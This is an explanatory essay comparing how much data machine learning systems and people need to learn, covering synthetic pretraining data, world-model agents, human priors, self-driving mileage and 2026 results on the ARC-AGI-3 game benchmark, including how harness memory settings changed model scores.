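A developer with unlimited computation can reduce the data needed even further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repetition with larger models, stronger penalties on large weights, and ensembles, in which several separately trained models make a prediction together. With 200 million tokens, the combination would need an estimated 5.17 times less data than the standard method to reach the same loss, if the models and the ensemble kept growing until the results levelled off. A single model an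 eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit after learning from its predictions, so most of the benefit doesn't require running every model after training. On mathematical text, the methods needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, from August 2026, instead uses a model that passes the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Trained on 100 million words, the model scored higher on every test than a GPT-BERT baseline limited to predicting the next word.

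### Making new training material

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the relations between documents to generate new training text instead of repeating existing text. A program searches the training text for pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as two articles about the same film. A language model learns to write one document of each pair when given the other. To do this, it has to identify what the two have in common and present it differently. The model then writes new documents related to existing ones throughout the collection, and the developer mixes these into the training text.

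Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens. It worked better than repeating the original text, and on question-answering tests it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. The comparison is by number of training tokens, so it leaves out the extra computation that the searching and writing take.

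Synthetic training data doesn't have to be about anything. In a cellular automaton, every cell of a grid changes at each step according to its neighbours, by a rule that all cells share. Lee and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of such grids with thousands of random rules and trained language models to predict them before showing the models any text. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier ones. They hoped this would make the models better at finding patterns in general. After only 164 million tokens of grids, a model with 1.6 billion weights ended up with 5.7% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The grids even seemed to help more than a preliminary stage with ten times as much web text.

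The result has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments and at first got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers that a network starts with for each token. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9%, and the grids no longer gave an advantage.

They also trained models with and without synthetic data using the same total computation. The models trained only on ordinary text had equal or lower prediction loss every time, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the models had to train on them repeatedly. Forgetting may be part of the reason, since the models given synthetic sequences first became worse at predicting them as soon as they moved on to text. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this, but it didn't clearly improve the models'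 predictions of ordinary language.

The grids did help in one case, when Stern and colleagues added them on top of a fixed amount of text instead of taking computation away from it. They improved models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not models trained on a billion. So practice on abstract patterns can make up for some missing text when a model has only about as much language as a child hears, provided that the practice uses additional computation.

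### Practising in an imagined world

An agent that learns by trial and error can need fewer real attempts if it practises inside a world model. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns this way.

The agent first plays a game and records what it sees, what it does and what reward follows. It trains its world model on these records. The model compresses each picture into a set of numbers, then predicts the next set and the reward from the current set and the agent's action.

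Now the agent can practise without the game. It starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again, repeating this for a number of steps. Many imagined games can start from the same recorded moment. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow after the imagined sequence ends. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that lead to high predicted rewards. When the agent returns to the real game, its new behaviour produces new records, which help correct mistakes in the world model. DreamerV3, the 2023 version, was the first system to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human demonstrations, a task that takes thousands of decisions.

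EfficientZero V2, the Atari player mentioned earlier, also uses its world model to plan. Before each move, it samples some possible actions, looks ahead from each, and repeatedly drops the less promising ones to examine the rest more closely. When it reuses records of old games, it uses its current, better model to work out again what it should have done.

After two hours per game, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29, because a few large victories pulled up the average. In Asterix, where rewards come quickly, it scored about 62,000 against 8,500 for the human player. In Private Eye, where the player has to search a city for clues, it scored 100 against nearly 70,000. A world model can only help an agent practise what it has some record of, so an agent that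 never finds a clue can't use the model to practise finding one.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, was the first agent to learn how to get diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings, without practising in the real game. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of video of paid players, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Labels in the recordings marked events that could serve as rewards, and the agent did all its trial and error inside the world model. It far outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

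The world model could also learn with very few recorded actions. When trained on all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard data, it learned most of what it did with the full set. Developers may therefore be able to use ordinary video for most of this kind of training. But the model was still trained on 2,500 hours of Minecraft, which is almost five years of play at ten hours a week.

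Byrnes, the commenter who would count all of AlphaZero's games against itself, also objects to counting only the real games or recordings here. He argues that imagined practice should count too, because people have to give up time to do it.

The objection is fair if the question is whether machines learn as people do, though some human rehearsal may take no waking time. Animal studies show that the brain replays recent experiences during sleep. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes suggested that people might also run fast, unconscious simulations while awake, but Byrnes finds this implausible. Nobody has counted how often people rehearse, so the amount can't be compared with the machine's.

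For an engineer, the value of imagined practice depends on the resources a real attempt uses. A program that writes software can run its code, which takes few resources and is more accurate than predicting the result. A robot learning to handle glass can gain much more from imagined practice, because real mistakes can break the glass.

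## How much of the gap comes from what people already know

An adult who tries an unfamiliar video game has spent years learning how things fall, what ladders are for and which creatures look dangerous. A network with random weights has to learn all of this from the game. In the LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that this makes many comparisons between people and machines unfair. In his view, how quickly someone learns a task depends largely on the priors they bring to it, and less on how they learn.

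### Why a good prior saves data

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how this works:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose two players want to know whether a key opens a door, and each relevant observation is 1,000 times more probable if it does than if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The first player has seen similar games and starts at even odds, so one observation raises the odds to 1,000 to 1. The second player treats this as one rule among a million equally plausible ones and needs three observations to become as confident. If the likelihood ratio is only 2, the first player needs about 10 observations and the second about 30.

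A prior can also exclude possibilities altogether. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Someone who assumes the numbers lie on a straight line needs only two of them to predict that 10 comes after 8. If they instead allow any curve with five adjustable coefficients, the next number could be anything, even after they have seen all four.

Poor priors can also slow learning by leaving too many explanations to check. A commenter on Knoche's essay brings up Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. It can learn a simple pattern from little data, but it requires infinite computation. It also gives more weight to short programs, which is itself a strong prior.

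### A game without familiar clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know by making some of that knowledge useless. The researchers built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door, then altered its appearance or controls without changing the shortest route to the door. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

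| Change to the game | What players could no longer rely on | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.8 |
| Screen turned 90 degrees | Things fall downwards | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | Habits of control | about 3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | How to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | What a key or a spike is for | 4.3 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | Where one can stand or climb | 4.7 |
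| Dangers drawn as coins and ice cream, the key as spikes | What things are for, with false clues added | 6.1 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder looks different | Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | All of the visual knowledge above | about 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, versus 3.3 in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

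Most of these changes made little difference to a learning program. Dubey and colleagues chose a program that earns extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict, and tested it on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were for, which things were objects, or where one could stand had no significant effect. The program needed more moves only when similar things looked different, which nearly doubled the number. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, which gives it a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

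The smaller game also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap the clues explain. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, while the program took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers redrew the game to hide what things were, people needed 6,500 key presses, so the program still took about 600 times as many. But these players still had most of their other knowledge. Even in the hardest version of the full game, people knew that the left key moves a character left and that objects don't vanish for no reason. Since nobody can test an adult who has no prior knowledge, the experiment sets only a lower limit on how much that knowledge contributes.

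Strong prior beliefs can also mislead people. In another small game, the screen showed a robot, a princess and empty space where rewards were hidden. All the human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program the same priors

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse by giving a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge that people have. EMPA describes every game in terms of objects, physics, agents and goals. An object may stay still, move by itself, or chase or avoid another. When two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other. The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind falls to zero.

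With ten kinds of object, this language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA treats them all as equally probable at the start and uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that fit what it observes. Even so, if each observation ruled out half the remaining games, 125 observations would be enough to leave one. EMPA gets informative observations by planning to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. It then simulates possible moves in the most probable game and breaks the goal into smaller steps.

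The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, drawn as coloured blocks so that players couldn't tell what objects did from their appearance. They scored each player on the share of levels completed and the number of moves it took. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a neural network method from the mid-2010s that starts from random weights, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished within 1,000 moves, when DDQN was still pressing keys at random. EfficientZero V2's Atari scores after two hours of play per game show that newer networks need much less practice.

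Commenters under Knoche's essay disagree about whether EMPA is evidence about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. One argues that it is not, because EMPA is not a deep learning system. Another replies that if a known learning method matches people once it has good priors, then much of human data efficiency must come from priors. He takes this, together with the results of Dubey and colleagues, to mean that people's learning method may not be very special.

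The reply is reasonable for these games but too strong as a claim about learning in general. The researchers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them, so the correct description of each game was always among its hypotheses. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to look at the screen. Its priors weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed about as often as DDQN. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether machines could acquire such knowledge from experience, and say that methods with less built-in knowledge might do equally well.

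### Evolution as pretraining

If people start with so much useful knowledge, they must either inherit it or learn it in childhood. Some people treat evolution as humanity's pretraining, which would make it unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random weights.

The size of the genome limits this comparison. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four and so worth 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it at 3 gigabytes, counting a full byte per letter, and notes that only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The leading AI models take up terabytes. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing every connection in the human cortex would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome can hold.

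The genome can, however, contain rules for making connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. To test how much ability such rules could encode, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one for recognising handwritten digits. The small network had 322 times fewer weights. The larger network recognised 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for an ordinary network after training.

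So evolution could store more in the genome than a count of its letters suggests, though probably not a whole language model. Patel assumes that a leading model has 5 trillion weights, which take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed by a factor of 322, they would still take up about 31 gigabytes, or about 40 times the size of the whole genome.

An inherited ability also doesn't necessarily make someone a faster learner. When Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, the network started at 76% accuracy but improved no faster than an ordinary network at the same accuracy. A network with inherited weights for digits was slightly slower than one with random weights at learning to recognise clothes. But inheriting just the first layers of the photograph network, which respond to simple visual patterns, helped with reading house numbers.

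Animals show a similar mixture of inheritance and learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by mothers of another species still build burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate but describes humans as an outlier because they spend so long learning. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose faces they are.

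Priors that matter in video games may also develop in childhood. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have some notion of an object by two months, begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and become good at recognising individual objects only at 18 to 24 months. Adult players slowed down most when they could not use the abilities that appear earliest. These abilities could be inherited or learned early, but the pattern suggests that general expectations about the world save more time than specific facts about keys and ladders.

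### Innate rewards

Evolution may also have specified what a brain should learn. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone suggested that AI developers have neglected this possibility. Pretraining gives a language model a single simple objective, but Marblestone thinks the brain may have many, which switch on in different regions at different ages. These objectives would take up little space in the genome, since a reward function can be a single line of code.

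A short rule can have wide effects if the rest of the brain learns to predict when it will apply. Marblestone explains this with a theory by Byrnes. Suppose that a primitive part of the brain makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another part learns to predict the flinch from anything the person knows, including the word "spider". Someone who hears that there's a spider on their back will then react without seeing it. Evolution had to encode only the simple visual trigger, and the person learned the other triggers.

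Marblestone calls this a hunch. As evidence he cites surveys of the mouse brain, which have found many more unusual cell types in the regions thought to produce innate reactions than in the cortex. Genes probably use special cell types to wire particular circuits without learning. The surveys therefore support the existence of innate circuits, but they don't measure how much data those circuits save. Knoche doubts that copying them would be easy, because although a simple drive such as curiosity may be compact enough to rediscover, other drives took evolution hundreds of millions of years to refine.

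### Skills that evolution did not prepare anyone for

People also learn quickly in areas where they can't have inherited much specific knowledge. Patel's example of an educated person learning a new programming language is one case. Another is controlling a robot arm remotely, which he says a person can learn within hours. AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with such robots, although developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

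Knoche answers that, in programming, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar software tool correctly after reading its documentation once. This is in-context learning, and it looks much like what an experienced programmer does. But Patel counts the material needed to train a skill into the weights, while Knoche counts what an already trained model needs to use a tool, so they are comparing different things. Knoche's answer works less well for robot arms, because there is usually no manual that would be enough.

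### Learning to drive

Knoche says that learning to drive takes people more than 30 hours, because those hours come after nearly two decades of other learning. A teenager already knows how objects move, how to judge distance and what a child near a road might do.

A teenager who practices for 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives about 900 miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, or about 220,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, about 11 million times as far as the teenager.

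Counting the teenager's whole life narrows the gap considerably. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's miles amount to 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the teenager's total, and Tesla's to 333 million, about 3,600 times. Patel puts the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude, which fits the Tesla figure but not Waymo's road miles. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion raises its ratio by about 360.

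These ratios are only a rough guide. A company doesn't necessarily train on every mile its cars drive, and many miles of empty motorway add little useful data. The companies also need their cars to drive more safely than a teenager who has just passed a test, so the ratios compare learning to different levels of skill.

Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer explains much of the remaining gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. A server for a leading language model has around 1,100 gigabytes. If a weight is roughly equivalent to a synapse, the driver's brain is several thousand times larger than the network in the car. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance, and self-driving companies have plenty of data. This is a plausible reason they drive so many miles, though the scaling laws for text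 may not apply to driving.

Byrnes accepts that 30 hours of lessons and a fleet's training data are not comparable. He proposes a fairer test, in which any known general learning method spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. He says that no existing method would produce a competent driver this way, because otherwise someone would have done it instead of the much harder work that Waymo and Tesla do.

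Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, fewer than a teenager has been awake but almost 600 times the length of the lessons. His guess therefore doesn't fully meet Byrnes's challenge, and he agrees that a few ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks. But Byrnes's argument from what companies have done is weaker than it looks, because a method that works but needs an enormous computer would not have been easier for them.

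### What the gap might mean for AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks that someone will discover a much better learning algorithm. He argues that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists, and that it must be fairly simple because its description fits in the genome. One brain design has learned farming, science and rocketry, none of which evolution prepared it for. He guesses that "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, and that general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

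The genome argument supports part of this view, since a brain that inherits few of its connections has to learn most of what it knows. But the argument doesn't show that the algorithm would run on so little hardware. To explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, Byrnes points to research on cause and effect, where confusion lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. That example shows that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it doesn't show that there is one to find here.

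Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. Bouchard considers general AI very unlikely within five to ten years because nobody knows how to solve six basic problems, including data efficiency, continual learning and generalisation. One of Bouchard's main examples is AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, before practising against itself for far longer.

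AlphaStar is the kind of example that Knoche considers unfair, because it started from random weights. Language models can learn a notation or a software tool from a few examples, which is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's claim that they have made no progress on any of the six problems. Unsolved problems also may not stay unsolved for long if AI systems can help with the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that poor data efficiency will slow AI-driven progress in AI but won't stop it from accelerating.

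Knoche believes that developers would close most of the gap by combining and scaling up known techniques: world models, better rewards, reuse of old experience, synthetic data and continual learning. Most of these save data by using more computation, so he expects training a general AI to take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer graphics chip provides. He also thinks that AI could automate many jobs even if it remained 100 times less data-efficient than people.

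He has good evidence for several of the parts separately, but nobody has shown that they work together on open-ended tasks. One of his examples is training on cellular automata, which he says saves both data and computation, but later tests by Stern and colleagues largely contradict that claim.

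## Working out an unfamiliar task from a few tries

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games built to measure how quickly a player learns something new within one session. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it has to rely on in-context learning and its own notes.

### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, press an undo key or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the shapes are or how to win.

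ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game, code-named cd82, in which one action turns a container and another dips it in paint. A player who tries the keys will soon see both effects. It takes more thought to realise that the container has to face the right way before the dip, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

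The designers tried to limit the knowledge players could bring. According to their technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. There are no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers also tested whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

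There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

### Counting moves

A player's score for a level depends on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

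If a person completes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, it would get 10%. A model that takes 20 actions gets 25%. In an official test, the model that needs 100 actions would score nothing, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping models at five times the human baseline, here 50 actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. A player who completes only the first four can score at most 67%, however few actions they take. The final score is the average over all games.

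The human baseline has changed since the launch. ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where about ten people played each game once. It first used the second-best player as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%. It explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so comparing players with the second-best person partly measured luck. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize's later comparisons between models and people also use the median.

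This median includes only people who completed the level, so the baseline describes successful players. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

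In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion, one commenter objected that the scoring was unfair to AI because a player loses points for doing worse than the baseline but gains none for doing better. The higher limit partly answers this, since a very efficient level can now make up for a poor one. But the scoring can't explain how badly models did at first. A model that took five times the baseline on every level would still score 4%, so a model that scored less than 1% must have failed to complete most levels.

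### Three ways to misunderstand a game

All the leading models scored below 1% at launch. The April version of the technical paper gives 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

Their successors did no better at first. In early May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models and the reasoning behind their moves, and found three common types of failure.

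Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out what this meant for the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one action turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another apply paint. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. People made a similar mistake in the small game with the robot and the princess.

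The third type of failure followed a success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite its mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving. The next level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored below half a per cent, but they failed in different ways that the scores alone would not show. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong explanation. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble turning any of them into a plan.

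Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5% around the start of June. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, because the same model had completed the much longer game Pokémon FireRed. They traced part of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.

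The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is about 42 grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of the game vc33, so the harness could drop the beginning of a level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

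This complaint was stronger than the one about the scoring formula. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning takes away an ability every human player had. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. He still rejects harnesses designed for these games.

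ARC Prize had a good reason to set that limit. A harness that Duke University researchers built after seeing three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. Custom harnesses have since become more general. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored 99% on the public games without changing any weights. The researchers used the stronger model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better result, which a first-time human player could not do.

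In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping private reasoning and compacting long conversations. The table shows the scores on the 55 hidden games, and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning effort setting.

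| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's methods | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

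With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With OpenAI's methods, the reasoning setting hardly matters. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when the setting is "none", so the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% probably comes mostly from how the harness handles the game's history.

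OpenAI used the higher result, 99.9%, to say in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the benchmark. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many people compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the standard harness. Constantin also notes that Astra without reasoning but with OpenAI's methods scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

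The title of that article goes too far, however, because the model and the harness both made a large difference. With the standard harness, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With reasoning kept and older material compacted, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra solved nearly everything in the hidden games. The difference between Astra's two results was how much of its own work it could reuse, and such reuse is a large part of learning within a session.

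### Astra's shorthand

In that memory, Astra chose to carry forward notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. It wrote much of this in a compact notation, a little like algebra, that it made up as it played.

In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured parts by clicking on controls. Astra referred to each part by the number of its colour. It wrote a three-step plan, in order, as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record where to click on the grid to turn something. In the game wa30, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, what the character was carrying and which way it faced.

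ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. In them, Astra linked each action to its effect and the effects to a goal, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. In effect, Astra had built a small world model out of text, which takes up far less of the input than a series of old grids.

When ARC Prize also let Astra run its own code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what it saw. This setup tests the model together with its tools, whereas the human testers had no computer or even a notepad.

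### Fewer moves than people

Using OpenAI's methods and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level.

The leading language models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. This is still true of programs that search by trying huge numbers of moves. The best entry in a small preview competition in 2025, a network that learned which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58%.

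Astra learned each of dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a successful human beginner, which is strong evidence against the claim that AI models always need more experience than people to learn something new. AlphaZero, by contrast, played millions of matches to learn a single game. The benchmark measures only one kind of data efficiency, the number of interactions with an unfamiliar game.

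Measured by cost, however, Astra was much less efficient than the human testers. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game, about 27 times as much.

People fail more often, which narrows the cost difference. With people succeeding 42% of the time on the public games, ARC Prize would pay them about $35 for each completed game, including the bonus, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. The hidden games are harder for people, so the ratio for those may be smaller.

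ARC Prize also offers a comparison that favours people far more, estimating that a tester's brain uses less than one cent's worth of electricity in a whole session. But the price of using Astra covers chips, buildings and OpenAI's other costs as well as power, while the figure for the brain leaves out the cost of raising and feeding an adult. For someone who wants a task done, the payments to testers are the fairer comparison.

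### Scores at the end of 2026

Several models have since come close to a perfect score. The table shows the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026. It also includes the standard-harness scores from the organisation's December announcement, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Highest score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
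| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores lower than GPT-6.2 Astra when each developer's own methods are allowed, but 11 points higher in the standard harness, where models have to rely on their own notes. Every model with both scores loses at least 16 points in the standard harness, so keeping the right information during a task remains a weakness when the software doesn't help.

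Smaller systems can learn the games too, if people design the software around them carefully. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a freely available Qwen model, compressed to run on one graphics card for nine hours without an internet connection. The program tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful bits of code in files, which it can reread after its input has filled up. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. The score required many other design choices, and Frieder concludes that no single one explains it.

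### Closed games and long preparation

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone but does not claim that the model is artificial general intelligence. It had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that.

One reason is that the games have deterministic rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can rule out a wrong idea. Someone learning to manage a shop or treat patients gets much less reliable evidence, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. The player also knows when a level is over, while people outside games often have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

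The count of moves also excludes experience from before the game, which includes decades of life for the human player and an enormous amount of training for the model. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for such priors, but no one has found a way to count them here. The result shows that Astra needs little new experience to learn a small puzzle game, but it doesn't show how much earlier experience made that possible.

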